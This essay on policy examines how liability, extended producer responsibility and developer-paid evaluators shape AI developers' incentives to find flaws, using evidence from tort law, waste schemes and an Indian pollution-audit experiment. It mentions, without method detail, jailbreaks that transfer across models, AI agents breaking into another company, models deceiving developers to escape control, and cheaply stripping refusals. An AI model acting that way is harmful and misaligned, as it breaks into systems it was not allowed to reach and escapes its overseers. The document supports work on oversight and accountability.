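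In the model, the victims are also the customers. If the $40 or $60 of harm fell on strangers instead, a company without liability would sell to all 100 customers at $50 and earn $5,000 whatever the test showed. The test would be worth nothing to the company, even if it had to publish the result. Under strict liability, the test would still be worth $175. This is a strong argument for strict liability where AI systems can help people commit fraud, break into computers or make weapons, because the victims had no part in the purchase.

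Strict liability works only if the company can pay. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls this the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose a developer has $10 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. A legal cap on damages has the same effect. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident.

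Victims must also be able to trace the harm. If a developer had to pay for only a tenth of the public's loss from the hypothetical jailbreak, finding it would be worth $7,500 to the developer instead of $30,000. The developer would then spend about $2,500 on the search and have a 47% chance of success.

Finally, Polinsky and Shavell assume that each company makes a different product, so one company's result gives no information about another's. This assumption fails for transferable flaws. A developer that publishes one gives customers reason to worry about its rivals' models too, which may reduce the commercial harm of publishing. Polinsky and Shavell's model also leaves out attackers, who could use what a developer publishes.

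Insurance can also discourage companies from looking for failures. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that learning about a risk can leave a cautious company worse off. If insurance costs $10,000 for a safe product and $90,000 for a dangerous one, and each is equally likely, a company that doesn't know which it has can insure for $50,000. If it investigates first, it will pay either $10,000 or $90,000. It may prefer the certain $50,000 unless the knowledge would also help it prevent accidents cheaply. In AI, insurers often don't price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude it, so a company that tests its agents may pay the same premium as one that doesn't.

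### Choosing ignorance

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner thought Shavell's 1992 analysis had overlooked a more basic difficulty. Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the product caused their injury, and often only the manufacturer can produce the evidence. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. She partly blamed the courts, which she said gave manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge".

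Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Science cannot answer some questions at any reasonable cost. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals and compare them with three million unexposed ones. Other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for an ordinary laboratory test. Courts made the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty. A manufacturer that ran no tests could usually expect lawsuits to fail, while one that tested might produce the evidence for a lawsuit. Even exemplary testing did not reliably protect a manufacturer.

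The argument only partly fits AI. A cancer may appear decades after exposure, and studying one chemical took six to eight years. Outside researchers can test many AI systems within days, so they can find failures the developer doesn't know about. But the developer keeps the records of what its system did in a particular case and the results of tests on models that outsiders can't access. Companies may also contest what outsiders find. Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

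In practice, ignorance does not always protect a manufacturer either. Wagner noted that two-thirds of the verdicts for women who sued over breast implants included punitive damages, which she linked to the manufacturers' failure to test. In a Missouri case, the court excused gaps in the neighbors' proof because a chemical plant had made that proof impossible by failing to record its toxic releases.

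### Evidence from cybersecurity and medicine

The most direct evidence that the risk of being sued leads companies to hide findings comes from companies hit by cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. After an attack, a lawyer often hires the investigators because American law keeps much of what they tell the lawyer out of a later lawsuit. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

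Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who at the company could learn the investigators' conclusions. Increasingly, they told investigators to write no final report. They also withheld documents from insurers and regulators because they feared that sharing them would end the legal protection. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* describes some lawyers' efforts, before any attack had happened, to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses.

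Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes a ruling in Washington, D.C., that forensic reports were not confidential because the company would have produced them in the ordinary course of business. Lawyers who expect such rulings have another reason to ask investigators not to write a report.

Interviews can't show how many later attacks a written report would have prevented, and Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality also helps lawyers keep control of a profitable business. But they found a response that Polinsky and Shavell's model omits. A company can investigate without creating a record, and its own engineers may then learn too little to prevent the next attack.

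Liability has also helped people discover dangers. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used it to develop better practices, which they credit with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) argues that a single company may not gain enough to justify investigating whether a precaution is worth its cost, but a court that has to decide the question produces an answer for the whole industry.

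This kind of learning comes after the injuries, and a confidential settlement can prevent it. The medical evidence also depended on many similar claims over many years, so we can infer little from it about a failure that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

### The law in December 2026

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt Directive 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products put on the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but is not liable for money the agent loses. The directive also covers damage to property and data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses its secret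 keys because of a flawed agent must rely on its contract or on other law.

Several of the directive's provisions affect companies' incentives to look for defects. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that its product was defective. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but its own failure to look is not enough. While it still controls the product, it also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by a missing security update, which gives it reason to keep searching after release.

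The directive doesn't cover harm from a model that a company is still testing and has not put on the market. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Incidents during testing have revived the debate (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In October 2026, socialists and Greens in the European Parliament wanted a new liability law, while the center-right considered the AI Act sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

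The United States relies mainly on state law and individual court decisions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows why developers might fear liability whether or not they look for failures. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. They allege that its monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and they offer this as evidence that the company could have known he was in danger. Without that system, they would have had no count to cite. But they also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model's safety tests, so it is not clear that searching less would have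 reduced its legal risk.

California passed a law in 2025, AB 316, that stops developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act the same year to let people bring product liability claims against AI developers under federal law. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their AI if the developers published specified information about their models. That would reward disclosure, but not necessarily the search for undiscovered flaws.

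### Making ignorance expensive and knowledge safe

Governments can require tests directly. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a regulator could perfectly control how much testing companies did, compulsory publication would no longer discourage testing. Real regulators know too little to control it that well. American rules, for example, require mattress makers to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes. They don't require longer tests or tests of whether the smoke is toxic. A similar duty for AI would work best for failures that regulators can already describe. It could still prevent a lot of harm, since FAR.AI broke into leading models using only known classes of attack.

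Enforcement can begin before anyone is injured. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts treat a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, which would make the failure itself a wrong against the community. To apply this to AI, a court would first need to decide how much testing was enough for a product that changes every few weeks.

Another remedy protects companies that report their own findings. If a test has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw, and the written result would add $500,000 to the developer's bill in a later lawsuit, the test carries $50,000 in expected liability on top of the $10,000 it might otherwise cost. Schwarcz and colleagues would make the records of an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer led it, and in return require companies to disclose specific evidence about the attack. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous, voluntary system for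 reporting AI incidents, modeled on NASA's system for aviation. They also suggest that insurers demand a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would make it expensive not to have one.

The objection to such protection is that some developers would have tested without it, and in their cases it only takes evidence away from victims. Lawmakers can reduce this loss by protecting the report but not what the developer does afterward. A developer could then report a flaw without the report being used as evidence against it, but would still have to pay if it left the flaw unrepaired and someone was harmed.

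Wagner proposed reversing the burden of proof for manufacturers that had not done minimal testing. A victim would need to show only exposure to the product and a serious injury that it might plausibly have caused. The court would then presume that the product had caused the injury unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had done minimal testing would face the ordinary rules, and one whose comprehensive tests had found the product safe would be immune from lawsuits. Wagner suggested that a scientific panel define the minimum and that companies get five to ten years to prepare.

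This remedy addresses the reward for ignorance most directly, and the EU's presumptions go part of the way toward it. As Wagner recognized, however, a manufacturer that has already done the minimum testing may hesitate to do more after a worrying first result. Protection for reported findings would reduce that hesitation, so the two remedies work better together. Complete immunity is harder to justify for AI than for a chemical with a fixed composition, because a developer can change its model after the tests end.

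When the same jailbreak works on four models, a victim may be unable to show which one the attacker used. American courts faced a similar problem over DES, a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. In 1980 California's supreme court let victims collect from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer could prove that it had not made the drug in question. Under such a rule, a developer that had never looked for the jailbreak would have to pay its share, but one that had found and repaired it before the attack could use dated records to avoid paying.

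## What would extended producer responsibility require of an AI developer?

Under extended producer responsibility, a government makes producers carry out or pay for a continuing task after they sell their products. Governments first used this policy for waste. Applied to AI, it would require developers to search for flaws in their released systems, or pay for the search, as a regular cost of doing business. They would have this duty whether or not anyone sued, whereas they pay damages only after someone has suffered harm and proved who caused it.

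### Where the policy came from

The Swedish researcher Thomas Lindhqvist proposed extended producer responsibility in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry. At the time, local authorities usually handled discarded products, and residents paid through taxes and charges. A manufacturer whose product was hard to recycle bore none of the extra cost, so it had little reason to change the design.

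*Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (Lindhqvist, 2000) describes five forms of producer responsibility. A manufacturer can pay for damage that its product provably causes, pay for collection and recycling, handle the old products itself, keep ownership of its products while customers use them, or provide information about them. Lindhqvist's main aim was better design. If a manufacturer has to pay to dispose of its refrigerators, it saves money by building ones that are easier to take apart.

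A producer can meet the duty alone by taking back its own products, but most join a collective scheme and pay fees to an organization that hires collectors and recyclers for all its members. This is cheaper, since one truck can pick up every brand, but it can weaken the incentive for good design. How much incentive remains depends on how the fees are set, according to the OECD's *Design for Environment Incentives from Extended Producer Responsibility* (2015). In the Netherlands, every new car carried the same €45 fee, so a carmaker saved nothing on fees by making its cars easier to recycle. Belgium's packaging scheme charged by weight and material, about 11 cents per kilogram for PET plastic and 41 cents for mixed packaging bound for disposal. Fees can also depend on a single design feature. Belgium charged €2.70 for an optical smoke detector and €30 for an ionic one, which may be radioactive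 as waste.

### What it achieved, and where it leaks

The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016) reported that about 400 schemes were operating worldwide. Korea's schemes had raised recycling rates to 74% for packaging and 62% for tires. In the European Union, the rates reached 64% for packaging and 84% for cars in 2011, and the 2015 study called producer responsibility rules the main driver. Poor data make it hard to separate the policy's effect from other causes, but in some countries, such as France, producers took over costs that taxpayers had been paying.

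The policy had less effect on product design. The 2015 study concluded that it contributes to design changes but is "seldom the triggering factor". A typical 1.5-liter water bottle in Europe became 12% lighter between 2000 and 2010, but producers had another reason to make the change, since lighter bottles are cheaper to transport. Many fees were too small to influence design. By 2013 Belgium's electronics scheme charged five cents for a laptop, and France's penalty for selling a mobile phone without a standard charger was one additional cent. *Lessons from France* (Heffernan, 2023) reported that people with long experience of the French packaging scheme said its design-based fees had not had the desired effect. For AI, this record supports using the policy to fund a defined job more than relying on it to make developers build safer models.

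Some sellers avoid paying. Hilton, Sherrington and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Producer Responsibility (EPR) and the Impact of Online Sales*, estimated that online free riding amounts to 5% to 10% of the value of the electronics market in OECD countries, but called the estimate speculative because no hard data exist. Many foreign sellers don't know about the duty, and authorities struggle to pursue those who do. Voluntary schemes have a worse problem because any company can stay out. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024) found that mandatory schemes appear to work better.

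Products can also outlast the companies that made them. Cassel (2023), in *Perspectives on Product Stewardship*, describes how early American electronics schemes sorted returned equipment by brand and billed each company for its own. This took too much work, so the schemes began billing companies by their share of current sales. A company with 10% of the market also paid for 10% of the "ownerless products", whose makers had gone out of business. Lindhqvist favored collecting money in advance, with a refund if disposal turned out to cost less than expected. Belgium's electronics scheme at first saved money for future waste, then switched to paying for each year's waste from that year's fees. The switch helped lower the fees, but this approach works only as long as enough companies keep selling.

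### Translating the policy to AI

Extended producer responsibility for finding AI flaws is an analogy, not a developed proposal. Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) come close to such a proposal in *Wasted large language models* by treating discarded models as waste, but they want to reduce the energy that developers use to train new models.

Just as a manufacturer has to collect old products, an AI developer would have to collect information about how its systems fail. It would have to monitor its models after release, for example by examining samples of conversations under privacy rules and repeating its safety tests after every update. It would also have to accept reports from anyone, investigate the plausible ones and tell the finder what it concluded. This is easier than recycling in one respect, because a recycler has to collect every battery, while a developer that runs a model on its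 own computers may need only one good report to fix it for all users.

A developer that keeps its model and sells access to it already has the kind of responsibility that Lindhqvist associated with ownership. It can observe failures and withdraw a dangerous version. A developer that lets people download its model gives up most of this control, but it can still provide information, such as a public list of known flaws and the versions that have them.

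Fees could depend on how widely a system is used. If a scheme charged $1 for every 10,000 conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would pay $3.65 million a year, and one with 100,000 a day would pay $3,650. But a little-used model that could help someone make a weapon may deserve a more thorough search for failures than a popular recipe assistant. The scheme would therefore also need to charge for risk, perhaps through higher rates for models with dangerous capabilities and for agents that can spend money or change other computer systems. The OECD warned in a 2015 study that producers who run their own scheme may fail to agree on fees that penalize some of them, or may use the fees to collude, so a public authority should set or supervise the rates.

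The fee should not rise with the number of flaws a developer reports, because the developer would then save money by not looking. A scheme could instead charge more when serious flaws remain unrepaired. It could also charge for serious flaws that outsiders find before the developer does, which would reward the developer for searching first. But this would give the developer another reason to keep outsiders away from its models, so the charge would work only if outsiders had a right to test them.

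A scheme would also need money for models their developers no longer support. A model that runs only on its developer's computers can do no more harm once the developer switches it off, although a similar flaw may remain in its successor. Downloaded models are harder to retire because, as Husom and colleagues point out, a copy may always be running somewhere.

Lindhqvist's advance payment could help here. A developer might deposit $1 million when it releases a downloadable model and recover the money in stages as people stop using the model. If the developer went bankrupt or stopped answering reports, the deposit would pay for receiving reports, testing the model and warning the businesses that still used it. The deposit might not cover a repair, which could require the original training data and people who know how the developer trained the model.

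### Waste can be weighed

A recycling target compares the amount collected with the amount available, and even for waste, the amount available can be uncertain. Officials can weigh the mercury thermostats that people return, but they have to estimate how many others were removed that year. In California, according to Cassel, the thermostat makers' recycling organization hired a consultant to develop a method for calculating the collection rate, then rejected the method when the results showed that the organization had missed its legal target.

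Some American officials grew tired of such disputes and began to measure convenience instead. They might check whether 90% of residents live within 15 miles of a permanent collection point for old paint.

Targets would be harder for an AI regulator to set. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a model has, and there is no common unit, like weight, for comparing a rude answer with a leaked medical record. Suppose two developers must each spend $1 million a year on searching. One rewords familiar jailbreaks in English and reports 400 minor flaws. The other tests agents in hospitals and finds three flaws, one of which would have exposed patients' records. Both meet the spending target equally, and the first does better on a target for the number of flaws found. A developer could meet either target by searching where it expects to find only minor flaws.

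Waste schemes have a milder version of this problem. In *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste*, a paper for an environmental campaign group, Hauschke (2026) warns that schemes may move money from preventing waste to managing it, where targets can be easier to meet. Hauschke wants a separate fee for prevention and cites Belgium's household packaging scheme, which must spend 2% of its budget on prevention. An AI scheme could likewise reserve part of its money for testing languages, occupations and combinations of tools that developers have rarely covered.

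Convenience standards would also carry over. A regulator can check whether a person without an account can report a flaw, whether the developer replies within a week, and whether testers can use the same version as customers. These checks are hard to dispute, and they would have helped the finder who reported chemical weapon instructions to xAI and received only an automated reply. But a good reporting form doesn't make anyone search for flaws, just as a convenient collection point doesn't make anyone bring in paint. Someone other than the developer has to choose at least part of what the testers examine, because the developer could otherwise steer them away from its worst problems.

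### How far the law already goes

Several laws impose parts of this responsibility under other names. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to a system's risk, and its Cyber Resilience Act of the same year covers the security of software and connected devices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the developers of the most powerful models. The table shows what companies must report. Its dates for the AI Act come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

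| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
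| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | September 11, 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

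The AI Act's term "provider" roughly matches "developer" as used here, but it also covers a company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name. The Act's listed high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, and the regulated products include machinery and medical devices. Article 72 comes closest to a duty to search for failures, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform for as long as people use them. Article 73 requires them to report and investigate serious incidents.

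Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. By that October, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies need, the one on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applying to AI in some regulated products since August 2, 2026, but European Parliament Research expects the high-risk rules for such products to apply two years later. A company that sells such a product would be unwise to rely on the later date without legal advice.

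For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the strongest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The act presumes this risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. Providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties after release, as CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) explains. The act also does not require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. A deployer might therefore discover a serious failure in such a model without the developer hearing of it.

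The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest toward producer responsibility in Lindhqvist's sense. From December 11, 2027, the act as adopted requires manufacturers to test their products' security regularly, provide a contact for reports, and supply free security updates for at least five years in most cases. They must also publish information about flaws they have fixed. Anthropic, Google and GitHub did not publish advisories after Guan's report. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in another supplier's component must tell that supplier. The act covers the remote computing that a product depends on, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. Many failures that matter for safety, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, are not security vulnerabilities.

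SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Critical safety incidents under the law include a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if nobody is hurt. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require faster reports from large developers.

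Most of these reporting duties apply only after an incident. Suppose the finder of the invented jailbreak tells one developer, with no sign that anyone has misused it. None of the laws in the table clearly requires that developer to tell a regulator or the other three developers. Duties to test and monitor could lead a developer to find such a flaw, but they let the developer decide where to look. Like liability, a duty to report incidents can also discourage a developer from looking. Extended producer responsibility would add most to existing law by requiring developers to share information about serious flaws before anyone exploits them and to pay for searches that others direct.

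### Who is the producer of an open model?

Waste laws usually place the duty on the company that puts a product on the market, such as a brand owner or importer. The AI Act does much the same. Its definition of a provider, quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so giving a model away doesn't by itself remove responsibility. The act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk.

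The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot read users' conversations or force them to install a fix. Requiring it to do the same monitoring as a developer that runs its own service would make little sense. But it can test the model before and after release, accept reports, publish warnings and offer a corrected version. Companies that run open models for paying customers can monitor how the models are used, and could pay fees based on the amount of use.

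Some copies will remain out of reach, like used electronics shipped abroad. The OECD's 2024 paper notes that fees do not follow exported goods to the country where they become waste. For online sales, Hauschke proposes that platforms check whether sellers have joined a scheme and take over the responsibility when no other company is within reach. A site that distributes models could similarly check that each widely used model has someone who answers reports. But if the site had to pay for every abandoned model, it might stop hosting the work of students and volunteers, so the duty should begin only above some level of use.

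Deployers who rebrand or substantially modify someone else's system, or use it for a high-risk purpose, take on the provider's duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. For general-purpose models, guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold is a poor guide to danger, because a person can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing, and the result may be much less safe than the original.

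Testing both the original model and the modified version would often be a better way to divide the responsibility. If the same prompts produce the failure in the original, its developer should pay to investigate and repair it. If only the modified version fails, the company that modified it should pay. The comparison costs little when both versions are available. The answer is less clear when a weakness in the original becomes dangerous only after someone connects the model to new tools, and the two companies would then have to share the cost.

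The Cyber Resilience Act usually requires at least five years of support, which is a long time in the AI industry. A developer that released four models a year and supported each for five years would be supporting 20 at a time. Husom and colleagues cite a study of 62 language models which found that researchers were moving on from new models sooner than they had from earlier ones. A shorter support period would suit a model that its developer can switch off after giving customers time to move. For a downloadable model, the period should depend on how many people still use it, because businesses and attackers can keep running it long after researchers lose interest.

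### What the duty would cost small firms

The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). This estimate covers all compliance work and doesn't show how much a company would spend on finding flaws. For a company with one such system, the total would be about 5% to 8% of annual revenue if that revenue were €500,000, and less than 0.001% if it were €5 billion.

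Lawmakers have given smaller firms exemptions and lighter rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms. The Cyber Resilience Act spares small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and much of SB 53 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These limits protect new competitors, but revenue is an imperfect measure of danger because a firm with ten employees can release a model that millions of people download.

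A collective scheme could reduce the cost for small developers without exempting them. Suppose 50 small developers would each have to spend $60,000 a year on receiving and investigating reports, or $3 million in total. If a shared office could do the work for $1.5 million, they would pay an average of $30,000 each. If fees depended on reach and risk, a firm with few users and a harmless product would pay much less than that, while a small firm with a popular and dangerous model would pay more.

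## Can an evaluator paid by the developer be trusted to find failures?

Developers can be required to pay for testing without being allowed to choose the tester. Under the auditee-pays model, the developer does choose, and it can hire a different tester next time. Frontier developers mostly buy outside evaluations this way, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

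In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator itself.

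Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have begun working in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

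### How the client's money affects the search

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator earns a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer. Reporting a serious flaw lowers the chance that the developer renews the contract from 90% to 70%, which costs the evaluator $60,000 in expected profit. If the evaluator keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that the public later learns of the flaw and the evaluator loses $2 million in other business, for an expected loss of $40,000. Keeping quiet is therefore $20,000 more profitable. If the chance of exposure were 5%, reporting the flaw would be $40,000 more profitable.

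An evaluator can also avoid the dilemma by not looking very hard. This saves money and leaves no lie for anyone to discover. The developer may not object, since it has reason to pay for far less searching than would be best for everyone, as in the jailbreak example.

Even evaluators who take no money from a developer need its permission to test unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that these evaluators may avoid damaging findings to keep that access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines.

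Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to judge how risky securities were, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities that depended on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that credit rating agencies' business interests affected their judgment. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the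 companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### The case for letting developers pay

Private contracts let evaluation start quickly. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, so an evaluator that waits months for a public body to assign the work may test an outdated model. A developer can have the work started before release, while it can still change the model or delay its release.

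A contract can also give evaluators access that outsiders lack, including training records, staff interviews and models the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Expertise is scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. A developer may know which of these groups can investigate a particular danger. Random assignment, if done carelessly, could send biologists to test a model's hacking abilities.

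Evaluators want to protect their reputations. Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR received non-public material from the company, yet its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this argument. METR (2026) published its original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and advised readers to use the original. In October 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since changed its practices.

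These cases show that a developer can let in evaluators who then criticize it publicly, but not how often evaluators soften or miss a finding. Credibility is also worth more to a nonprofit known for its evaluations than to a company that sells many services. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damaging finding could hurt its other work. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law since 2002 has restricted what financial auditors may sell to their clients.

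### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing how auditors are assigned and paid comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

The rules included safeguards against dishonest auditors. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could withdraw certification for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

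Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and people from the plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

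Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

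In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also commissioned repeat checks at plants under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did in the repeat checks. Auditors favored numbers just below the limit, which looked compliant without being suspiciously low. The table shows how many particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

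| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining gap in the table shows. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms joining the experiment.

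Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at plants in the new system were lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

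The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants with moderate violations therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI evaluator's report could likewise have little effect if neither the developer nor a regulator acts on it.

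The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They also argued that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measurement, even an assigned auditor would have reason to skimp on it.

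Limited evidence suggests that checking and accuracy pay mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the new system was falling during the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began. The researchers didn't randomize this change, so something else could have caused the jump. They also found tentative evidence that after a recent repeat check on one of their clients, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

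The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would pay into one. It also lasted only two years, and the people doing the repeat checks might eventually have colluded with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

### Checking a search instead of a measurement

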